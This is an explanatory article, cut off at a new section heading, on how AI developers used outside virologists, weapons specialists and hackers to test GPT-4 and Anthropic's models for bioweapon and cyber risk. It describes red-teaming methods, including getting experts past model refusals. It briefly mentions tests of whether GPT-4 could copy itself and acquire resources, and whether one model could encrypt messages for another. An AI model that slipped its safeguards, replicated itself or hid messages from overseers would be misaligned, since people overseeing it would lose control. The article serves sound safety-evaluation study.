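# The outside experts behind AI developers' early tests for biological and cyber weapons risk, 2022 to 2024

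## Why did AI developers need outside experts on weapons and hacking?

Between 2022 and 2024, the companies that build large AI models began to test whether those models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Their best-known products in those years were language models, which learn to predict the next word from an enormous body of text and are then trained further to become assistants. These models learned some virology without anyone setting out to teach it to them, because their training text contains scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology, as Anthropic explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

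The people who built the models mostly knew machine learning, so they turned to domain experts to test for weapons risk. These experts specialized in fields relevant to the threat, such as virology, weapons inspection or computer intrusion. Many were contracted experts, meaning that a developer paid them or their firm for a piece of work without hiring them as staff.

Much of the early work was called red teaming, which means testing a system as an adversary would in order to find what harm it allows. The term came from computer security, and its meaning broadened when AI developers adopted it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it was using "red team" for several kinds of probing, including plain stress tests, and was looking for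 clearer terms. Later that year the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, defined red teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities and other flaws. This definition is still broad, so a developer who reports that experts red-teamed a model may mean anything from open-ended questioning to a planned programme with scored answers.

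### What an engineer could not judge

Earlier red teaming did not need specialists. Anthropic used crowdworkers, ordinary people hired online, because most people can recognise an insult or incitement. Anthropic later ranked ways of evaluating AI systems by difficulty, and rated red teaming by domain experts for national-security threats as harder than crowdwork.

A machine-learning engineer can measure how often a model refuses a technical question about a pathogen and how much its answer changes when the question is repeated, but judging whether the answer is correct takes expertise in the subject. Fluency is a poor guide to correctness. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's wrong answers about weapons often looked persuasive and that its longer answers were more likely to contain errors.

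Searching the web only partly makes up for a lack of expertise. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results on GPQA, a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching. Skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right after more than half an hour per question with the open web, compared with 25% for guessing. Specialists got 65%, or 74% after removing questions they later recognised as flawed. Since specialists also get many questions wrong, a careful tester wants more than one.

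An answer can also be entirely accurate but still useless because it omits something a practitioner would need. Much of the missing information is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing laboratory or technical work and seldom write down. A reader who has never done the work cannot tell that anything is missing.

Danger is harder still to judge, because it depends on what an attacker lacks. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company and its experts began by asking which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent it must be to matter. Causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so an attacker may gain little from one alarming paragraph and more from a dull one that supplies the step where a capable person would have got stuck. The danger also depends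 on what is already public, which people outside the field can get badly wrong. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that online resources held more dangerous material than the team had realised.

Hacking is a partial exception because engineers at an AI company write software for a living and can run attack code on a sealed-off computer to see whether it works. Nobody can test a paragraph about a pathogen that way. OpenAI still contracted outside security specialists for GPT-4. Among other things, such specialists know what existing hacking tools can do, so they can tell whether a model adds anything.

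The outside experts also depended on the companies. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) observed in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the policy institute RAND, that much of the specialised knowledge for assessing AI threats lay within the companies. The companies knew their models. Anthropic, for example, had to teach its biosecurity experts how to use a model and get past its refusals before they could judge it.

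Specialist judgement may also stop being enough as models improve. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warned that people would need more and more knowledge to assess the output of more capable models. By February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, thought the field was reaching a point where even experts could not assess that output reliably.

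### Uplift

The risk from an AI model depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available, usually the internet. An accurate answer about a dangerous subject does not by itself add risk, because the same answer may be easy to find online.

In an invented, harmless example, forty volunteers with no laboratory training each write a plan for keeping a yeast culture alive for a month. Twenty may use only the internet, and the other twenty may also use a language model. A microbiologist who does not know which group wrote each plan marks it out of 10. The internet group averages 4 and the model group 5.5, so the uplift is 1.5 points. Even if the model working alone would have scored 9, the uplift is still 1.5, because people ask poor questions and ignore good answers.

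The choice of measure can change how large the model's effect appears. Suppose a plan needs 8 marks to work, and two people in the internet group and five in the model group reach that score. The model group has produced two and a half times as many workable plans, although its average rose by only 1.5 marks. With twenty people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three people.

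Real trials have the same structure, and their results depend heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Among those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Tacit knowledge probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, though the models also listed wrong materials for people to order. Only nine people completed the sequence, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

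In July 2023, Anthropic listed a comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Casagrande (2023) told senators that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison. Gryphon, a biosecurity firm, had been red-teaming models for Anthropic, and Casagrande acknowledged that red teaming could show what information a model had without showing that the information helped anyone. For at least the first year, then, developers relied largely on expert opinion.

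### The parts of a danger test

A full test for dangerous abilities has eight parts, done in order. OpenAI's January 2024 study is a good example because the published account shows who supplied most of them.

| Part | What it is | Supplier in OpenAI's January 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps a model could make easier | OpenAI chose to study access to information about known biological threats |
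| Questions | Tasks that probe the steps that matter | Gryphon |
| Correct answers | What a competent specialist would reply | Gryphon |
| Rubric | A written scoring guide that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark | Gryphon |
| Testers | The people who question the model or attempt the tasks with its help | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students; Gryphon ran their training |
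| Grading | Marking the answers against the rubric | A Gryphon specialist, then a second outside expert, then an automatic check by an OpenAI model |
| Threshold | The score at which a result becomes worrying | 8 out of 10, which OpenAI published |
| Release decision | Whether to put the model on sale, and with what safeguards | None, since GPT-4 was already public |

This division is slightly too neat, because Casagrande is a listed author of the study and Gryphon may have had a say in the parts that look like OpenAI's own. The team was least confident about the threshold, writing that turning scores into a calibrated level of risk "turns out to be difficult".

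OpenAI supplied the model. The biologists with doctorates used a research-only version, which answers dangerous questions without refusing and which a developer gives only to vetted testers. (OpenAI now calls such versions "helpful-only".) Without one, a test partly measures how well the testers get around refusals. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, and some of them lost a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

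Gryphon and OpenAI also had to manage an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. They built the tasks so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for any one weapon, and they kept the tasks and rubrics private. The precaution is sensible, but it means outside readers cannot check whether the questions were good.

Testing a model for biological or cyber weapons risk takes specialist knowledge of the threat, which goes into the threat model, the questions, the correct answers and the judgement of what counts as dangerous. A developer could have some of these in-house and buy others. It might buy everything up to and including the grading, so that its tests rest on outside knowledge, but set the threshold and decide on release itself. Its reliance on outside experts can also decrease over time. Anthropic told the Frontier Model Forum that its method ended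 by turning the experts' findings into repeatable tests. A developer that owns a question and its marking guide can use them on the next model without calling the expert back.

These tests gained a formal use when developers published their own catastrophic-risk rules. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The main early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023.

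### Four relations between expert and developer

The term "outside expert" covers several arrangements that differ in who pays and who controls the results. A paid contractor does work that a developer commissions, as Gryphon did for Anthropic. These contracts usually restrict publication. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI released terms that require assessors to keep its information confidential and submit publications for its approval. OpenAI also promises that no payment depends on a result. The first contractors may have signed different terms.

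RAND paid for its study with donations from supporters and its own income, so no developer was the client. But it still needed AI laboratories to give it secure access to the models, which gave the laboratories some leverage.

Developers can also hire specialists from the field as employees, but then no outsider vouches for the result. Microsoft came close to this in late 2022, when more than 20 of its own staff from law, policy, engineering and security tested an early GPT-4. For national security, however, it gave access to a separate small group of specialists and interviewed them. Anthropic was recruiting for its red team by July 2023, and it advertised for technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly.

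Government testers can draw on resources no company has. Anthropic says governments have distinctive knowledge of hostile groups' plans and intentions. RAND's researchers, by contrast, used no classified information. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case of government testing, in which staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, began assessing how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with biological research tasks.

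One person can have more than one of these relationships. Of the 45 researchers who played attackers in RAND's donor-funded study, 18 came from Gryphon, which was working for AI developers in the same year. This overlap suggests that few people were qualified for the work, though it is not evidence of bias.

### Main events, August 2022 to December 2024

- **August 2022:** GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to probe it.
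- **February 2023:** Gryphon Scientific begins working with model developers.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card that summarises the experts' findings.
- **21 July 2023:** Leading developers commit at the White House to internal and external security testing.
- **25 July 2023:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testifies at a U.S. Senate hearing.
- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic publishes its account of more than 150 hours of red teaming with biosecurity experts.
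- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI that covers weapons-related testing.
- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches its AI Safety Institute.
- **1 December 2023:** OpenAI closes applications to its Red Teaming Network, an open call for domain experts.
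- **6 December 2023:** Casagrande submits his statement to a Senate forum on AI risk.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- **January 2024:** RAND publishes its attack-planning study, and OpenAI publishes its study with Gryphon.
- **July 2024:** Los Alamos begins assessing GPT-4o on biology tasks.
- **21 November 2024:** OpenAI publishes a white paper on its external red teaming.
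- **December 2024:** The US and UK AI Safety Institutes publish a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model.

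## What did the experts hired by OpenAI find in GPT-4?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 of them tested the model before its release in March 2023. OpenAI concluded from their work that GPT-4 could save time for someone researching a weapon, but that the model alone was not enough to build one. It also concluded that GPT-4 was in most respects no better than hackers' existing tools.

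### Who the testers were

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists thirteen fields from which the company drew most of its testers. Four of these relate to weapons and hacking: chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity and nuclear risks. The rest include law, education, fairness and disinformation, so many of the testers were probably not looking for catastrophic risks. OpenAI picked fields where earlier AI systems had shown risks or where users were taking more interest in language models, then picked people with research or work experience in those fields.

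OpenAI acknowledged that the way it chose the experts was biased. It favoured people with higher degrees or industry careers, and most of those chosen had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought the bias had probably affected what the testers probed and how they interpreted it, and that it favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The weapons testing may have missed practical matters, because academics and policy researchers know the published science but may know less about how a criminal group or a secret weapons programme operates.

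Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark, instead got access through a preview programme for OpenAI's customers, as he explained in a recording that the 80,000 Hours podcast released in late 2023. Waymark had a record of giving OpenAI useful feedback.

In the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4 over several months. She spoke to more than a dozen of them, most of whom were paid about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester would have earned $1,000 to $4,000, and fifty testers would have cost at most $200,000 in fees, which is a small sum for a government.

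Three of the people Murgia interviewed worked on weapons, hacking or crime:

- Andrew White, an associate professor at the University of Rochester, is a computational chemist with an interest in drug design.
- Lauren Kahn was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, where she studied how military uses of AI could start or escalate a conflict by accident.
- Heather Frase, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had experience of testing major defence systems. She examined whether GPT-4 could help people commit crimes.

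OpenAI's technical report thanked 41 outside testers by name but did not give their employers or fields. It said their participation was not an endorsement of the company's plans for the model. The names include Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in defence against chemical weapons; Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer; and Andrew Lohn, who worked on AI and cybersecurity at the same Georgetown centre as Frase. The list is consistent with *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (Gaulkin, 2023), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article which reported that the testers included experts in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads.

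OpenAI said it had recruited people with expertise in biorisk, but neither Murgia nor Gaulkin identified one. The list of names leaves out at least ten testers, and the biorisk experts may be among them.

OpenAI also had some weapons expertise on its staff. In the technical report, it credited one employee, Sarah Shoker, with the red teaming on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. Shoker co-wrote a 2023 paper about confidence-building measures for AI with Hecla, Lohn and others, which Ahmad and colleagues cite, so she may have found some of the testers through professional contacts. But one credited specialist is not much expertise for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together, which helps explain why the company wanted outsiders.

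### Which versions they saw

The testers worked with several versions of the model. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, was trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards. Others were drafts of the model that OpenAI eventually released to the public. The experts found the base model, which was trained only to predict text, hard to use, so OpenAI did not concentrate on it.

GPT-4-early was close to a research-only model, but it still refused some harmless requests. Kahn told Gaulkin that she spent about 10 hours testing the model directly, mostly using a version without safeguards, to "push the upper bounds" of its knowledge.

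OpenAI first guessed which areas were most dangerous and had experts test GPT-4 in them. It then adjusted its guess and repeated the process as it added safeguards. As part of the same programme, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found it ineffective at doing so.

### What they found about weapons

OpenAI's main finding about weapons was that GPT-4 made research faster. The testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, and the information was no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the chief risk was the model's ability to gather hard-to-find public information and explain it to someone without training. OpenAI thought individuals and groups with no formal scientific education would benefit most.

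The model could also comment on a user's plan to acquire what a weapon requires, and it gave useful information about equipment, facilities and suppliers. It could modify some harmful compounds already described online, but the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

However, many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained mistakes that could delay or sabotage an attacker. For example, GPT-4 repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. OpenAI also pointed out that a weapon requires more than information. Export controls and licensing often make materials and laboratory equipment difficult to get. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a US security institute, told Gaulkin that he was glad OpenAI had said so, and that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after getting the materials.

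John Burden, who studied AI evaluation at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons, but he thought the time saved was more worrying.

### Why White was alarmed and Kahn was not

White told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. That seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that the testers could not get new substances out of the model, but both accounts may be accurate. Suggesting a compound is much easier than designing one that works, and Murgia did not report that anyone had made White's compound or checked its effects. White had also connected GPT-4 to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, whereas OpenAI's statement appears to be about the model alone.

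Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI described a similar arrangement, in which an unnamed tester used GPT-4 with search and planning tools to find chemicals for sale that were related to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

White thought GPT-4 already posed a danger. He expected it to make everyone faster and more accurate at chemistry, but also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". Kahn wanted to find out whether GPT-4 was much more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin, although she found the step-by-step detail of its answers "a little bit novel". She sounded more surprised when Murgia quoted her two weeks later, saying she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems.

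The two disagree less than these remarks suggest. Kahn was judging the model by itself, and she told Gaulkin that the question would need another look if someone connected it to other systems, as White had done. Their subjects also differed. A chemist can easily see how a better search of the chemical literature might cause harm, while someone who studies military escalation is asking about states that already have weapons and hackers. Many of the testers Murgia interviewed shared White's concern about connecting the model to outside systems. By then OpenAI had launched plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services. OpenAI said it had tested them before launch, but Gaulkin could not establish whether the weapons experts had been able to try them.

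### What they found about hacking

OpenAI contracted outside cybersecurity experts, whom it did not name, to test whether GPT-4 could help someone find and exploit flaws in software. The model could explain some flaws if the program was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. It was less effective than existing tools at discovering new flaws, and it did not improve on them for scouting a target or moving through a network.

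GPT-4 did better at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access. It struggled to identify targets or use recent information, but it could write a convincing message once a tester supplied background about a person. One tester used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. OpenAI described the cyber risk as a continuing trend of models making certain steps of an attack cheaper.

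These results are easier to interpret than the ones on weapons, because the experts could compare the model with existing tools. But OpenAI did not report the number of flaws or attempts. The results may also slightly understate what the released model could do, because OpenAI attributed GPT-4's weakness in cyber operations partly to its small context window, and the final model could handle longer texts than some of the early versions.

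### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI used the experts' work to train the model to refuse harmful requests. For example, it collected extra training data on requests for dangerous chemicals, and the March 2023 model refused a request of this kind that an early version had answered.

OpenAI added some of the testers' questions to a larger set of prompts that it used to train GPT-4. The model answered each prompt, and a second copy of GPT-4 compared the answer with a human-written rubric and sorted it into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe one. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

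Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer during the testing. Murgia went further and wrote that the findings had allowed OpenAI to ensure that results like White's would not appear in the public version. OpenAI more cautiously reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but that people could still get around the safeguards and "many risks still remain".

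### Why the findings are hard to weigh

OpenAI said the exercise was qualitative and not a comprehensive evaluation. The testers mostly used their own judgement about what to ask, which can reveal unexpected problems but is a poor way to measure them. If a tester found nothing alarming in 10 hours, the model may have been harmless in that area, or the tester may have asked the wrong questions. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for harmful content, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it was "very difficult to predict how these models will be used".

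The comparison with search engines is the closest the exercise came to measuring uplift, but it is a weak measurement. OpenAI did not publish how many questions were asked or how long each took, and the exercise did not compare people using the model with a separate group working without it. Gaulkin noted that speed had not been rigorously tested.

The testers also differed from the people OpenAI was worried about. They were specialists, who know what to search for and can spot a wrong answer. OpenAI concluded that untrained people would gain most from the model, which is plausible, but it had not observed any untrained people using it. They might have saved more time than the specialists, or lost all the time they saved by following a convincing mistake. OpenAI first published a comparison with a control group in January 2024, in its study with Gryphon.

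The weapons tests didn't produce scores either. OpenAI ran automatic tests with numerical results, but these measured how often the model produced hate speech, advice on self-harm and other forbidden content. Ahmad and colleagues' example of a GPT-4 finding that became a measured test was about encryption. The testers noticed that the model could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then examined whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read. Without a score on weapons, nobody could say how much more dangerous the next model was.

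The exercise gave good reason to think that GPT-4 could speed up weapons research, but very little indication of how much that would matter. Kahn thought it was worthwhile mainly because it was exploratory and brought policymakers and technologists together.

### From one exercise to a standing network

In September 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of people it could call on at any stage of a model's development. Until then it had selected testers separately before each major release. Members might work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid them for each project and usually required a confidentiality agreement, which could last indefinitely.

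The invitation partly corrected the bias of the GPT-4 group, whose only African member, according to Murgia, was a lawyer in Nairobi. OpenAI now gave priority to geographic diversity and looked for people who spoke more than one language. It named 26 fields of interest, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The list was open-ended but did not name biosecurity or weapons control. Such a pool is better suited to getting a few hours from many kinds of people than to building a long test of one threat, which takes the same specialists weeks or months.

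The number of outside testers grew to more than 100 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They started with early versions of the model, and OpenAI turned the risks they identified into structured measurements. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* still listed the network as part of the company's testing, alongside specialist testing organisations and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

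Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in November 2024, said the company's own teams usually made the first decisions about what to test, because they knew the model and had seen the early results. Outsiders then narrowed or widened the list. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledged that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. White is a possible example. He had been using GPT-4 since September 2022, and in May 2023 the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023) publicised a journal article in which he described such models as the future of his field. For a researcher in that position, early access may have been worth more than the pay of $100 an hour.

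Ahmad and colleagues also wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. The GPT-4 exercise had neither, and OpenAI decided what was acceptable after the experts reported their findings.

By November 2025 OpenAI had split the work into red teaming, which now meant attacking particular safeguards, and "subject-matter expert probing", in which experts explored what a model could do. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for its user, a panel of experts devised their own biological scenarios and worked through them with a research-only model. They then scored how much its guidance would help a novice and how much it would help someone like themselves. These scores are still expert opinion, but OpenAI can compare them from one model to the next.

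OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls on evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's abilities, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models, and to report how many results were spoiled because the model refused to answer. The GPT-4 testers explored the model's abilities and tested its safeguards in the same few months, on versions that kept changing, and OpenAI reported the results together.

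## What did Gryphon Scientific do for Anthropic?

Anthropic began its testing with a single threat, biology, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in thirteen fields with dozens of people. Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a small firm that started working with AI developers in February 2023. Gryphon found that leading models could give accurate and useful information about every stage of making a biological weapon, though often unreliably. Anthropic thought the models of 2023 added only a little to the danger, but it expected that to change within two to three years.

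The two main public accounts of the project come from Anthropic and Gryphon. Anthropic published its account in late July 2023, saying that the work had taken six months but not naming the firm. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified Gryphon that November. Casagrande gave Gryphon's account in December, when he told senators that Anthropic had approached the firm first.

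### The people and the hours

Margaret Rush, Gryphon's chief scientific officer, presented the firm to a US intelligence research agency in October 2023. In *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), she described a small consulting company that had worked on health, safety and security since 2005. Its data science group was already using language models to explain vaccine misinformation.

Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, also briefed White House officials on the danger, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). For the work with developers, he used an undisclosed number of staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

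Logan Graham had led Anthropic's Frontier Red Team since November 2022. The team looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. His background was in machine learning and technology policy. In a CV submitted to the US Congress, Graham (2025) wrote that he had built the first system for testing whether the most advanced models pose national security risks, and had directed 15 researchers and "dozens of external contractors".

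Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with the biosecurity experts. One person working full time could do 150 hours in less than four weeks, so this was a modest amount of work for a six-month project. Four to fifteen of the GPT-4 testers together spent about as much time, but Anthropic's hours all went into one subject. The figure may cover only the time the experts spent with the model, and leave out Gryphon's work on the questions. Semafor attributed all the hours to Gryphon, while Anthropic wrote only of "top biosecurity experts", who could have included people from outside Gryphon.

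### Who supplied what

Anthropic supplied the model and a secure interface built for the project, without the monitoring and enforcement tools it uses for ordinary users. It also taught the biologists how to question the model and get past its refusals. Because the model still refused some requests, it was apparently less permissive than the research-only version that OpenAI provided for its later study with Gryphon.

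Gryphon wrote the questions and supplied people who could judge the answers. According to Anthropic, the two companies developed the threat model together.

It is less clear who did the automation. Anthropic wrote that "we developed quantitative evaluations of model capabilities", while Casagrande wrote that Gryphon tested simulated older models "in collaboration with the developers". Most likely, Anthropic built and ran the software and Gryphon supplied the content, since only Anthropic controlled the models.

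### Several dozen questions, at least ten times each

Gryphon first divided the making and use of a biological weapon into stages, from choosing an agent to carrying out an attack. It then wrote several dozen questions about the points where an attacker would probably lack critical knowledge. Casagrande called the questions themselves a rubric and did not explain how Gryphon marked the answers.

Covering every stage matters because an attacker can fail at any of them. A model that answers virology questions well but can't answer any about the later stages would do well on a general biology exam, but it could not help an attacker with most of the work. The questions also had to cover subjects that no university teaches, which is one reason Anthropic could not simply hire a virologist.

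The next step was to ask the model each question at least ten times. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and an invented one the next.

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 20% of the time. A tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing this ability. If the tester asks ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance that every answer is wrong falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%. A tester who asked forty such questions once each would expect to find eight that the model could answer, compared with about 36 if they asked each one ten times. After asking once, the tester would probably conclude that the model knew little, even though the results from ten attempts would be alarming.

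Repetition can also make a model look more useful than it is. In the example, someone who asks ten times gets about two correct answers and eight wrong ones, and has to tell them apart. A trained scientist may be able to do that, but a novice often can't. Ten trials are a good way to find out what a model knows, but the number of questions it answers correctly at least once is a poor measure of how much it would help an untrained person.

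### Testing stand-ins for older models

Gryphon also wanted to know how fast the models were improving. It tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions "asked 10,000 times". The simulated older models did significantly worse.

Ten trials would have been too few for this purpose. If an older model is right 1% of the time and a newer one 3%, there is about a two in three chance that neither will give a correct answer in ten trials each. With 10,000 trials each, the older model gives about 100 correct answers and the newer one about 300, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. A test this large can detect an ability while it is still too rare for a user to notice.

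It also produces far more text than Gryphon's staff could have read. If Casagrande meant that each question was asked 10,000 times, a dozen questions would give 120,000 answers for every version of the model. At one minute per answer, marking them would take 2,000 hours, more than thirteen times the expert time Anthropic reported. Software must have done most of the marking, so the result depends on how well it marked.

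Neither company explained how it simulated the older models. Anthropic reported signs that its larger models were more capable, so the companies may have used smaller models in place of earlier ones. If so, the test measured the effect of size, and the conclusion about time depends on models continuing to grow as they had before.

### What the two sides reported

Casagrande's account sounds more alarming than Anthropic's. He wrote that the models gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage. They answered almost all the questions correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. They could help experienced scientists with stages outside their training, and people with less training with basic choices and failed laboratory procedures. A member of his team who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a potential pandemic virus found that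 the models could solve common problems with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

Anthropic wrote that its models could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge, but not often in most of the areas it studied. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told senators much the same the day before. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said the study had concentrated on steps that require knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". The models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

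The two companies' accounts are compatible and differ mainly in emphasis. A model that answers most questions correctly one time in five is unreliable, but over ten trials it will answer almost all of them correctly "at least sometimes". However, Casagrande was writing about leading models in general and may have included results from other developers.

Anthropic thought a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible, though it said both effects were probably small. In this respect it went further than its evidence, because the project had not measured uplift. For evidence on uplift, Casagrande referred senators to an experiment that RAND had run with Gryphon's help.

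Anthropic acted on the findings before it published them. It changed its models' training to help them better distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and it added classifiers, separate programs that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Both measures were in its public model by late July 2023. Anthropic reported that the training change "meaningfully" reduced harmful output, but gave no figures. Amodei also told senators that the company had briefed US officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results "disquieting".

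### The forecasts and how they have fared

Anthropic expected the risk to become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", unless developers did something about it. Amodei told senators there was a substantial risk that models could fill in all the missing pieces by then. Casagrande thought it might happen sooner. He wrote that Gryphon would probably have concluded that the risk was low if it had done the study a year earlier, and that models that could "truly aid misuse" might already have been available if it had done the study a year later.

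Both forecasts extrapolated from a recent trend, which some specialists thought was a mistake. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Semafor that people tend to imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget the difficulties their users run into. She had found in her research that each stage of a weapons programme needed different, highly trained experts, whose tacit knowledge a model could not reproduce. Her objection applies to the design of Gryphon's test, because questions with written answers can only test knowledge that can be written down.

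Anthropic's forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It described this as a precaution, since it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons. In June, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its upcoming models could help people with no scientific background create dangerous agents. In July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

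Developers were less tentative in 2026. In June, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (the one for known weapons). It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. In September, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon. By then, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had jointly warned Congress about AI and biological weapons, as Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported.

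By the developers' own judgement, Anthropic got the timing about right, while Casagrande's date now looks too early. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which people with access to Claude did no better than people with only the internet. The trial is weak evidence because it had just eight participants and its tasks were basic. But Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, which it made because it could not rule the danger out, also came more than a year after the point at which Casagrande thought truly dangerous models might exist.

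There is less support so far for Amodei's stronger claim, that models might fill in all the missing pieces. In the eight-week laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, novices using models from mid-2025 were no more likely than others to complete the core tasks. Even the most recent models have obvious gaps on harder tasks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, its testing for the second threshold, which concerns novel weapons, included two demanding scenarios for participants to work through. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

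Counting attacks could not settle the question, because the forecast was about models without safeguards and the developers added safeguards. Most of the evidence is what developers say about their own models, and it still depends on a few specialists. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that some of the most important evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

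### The second contract

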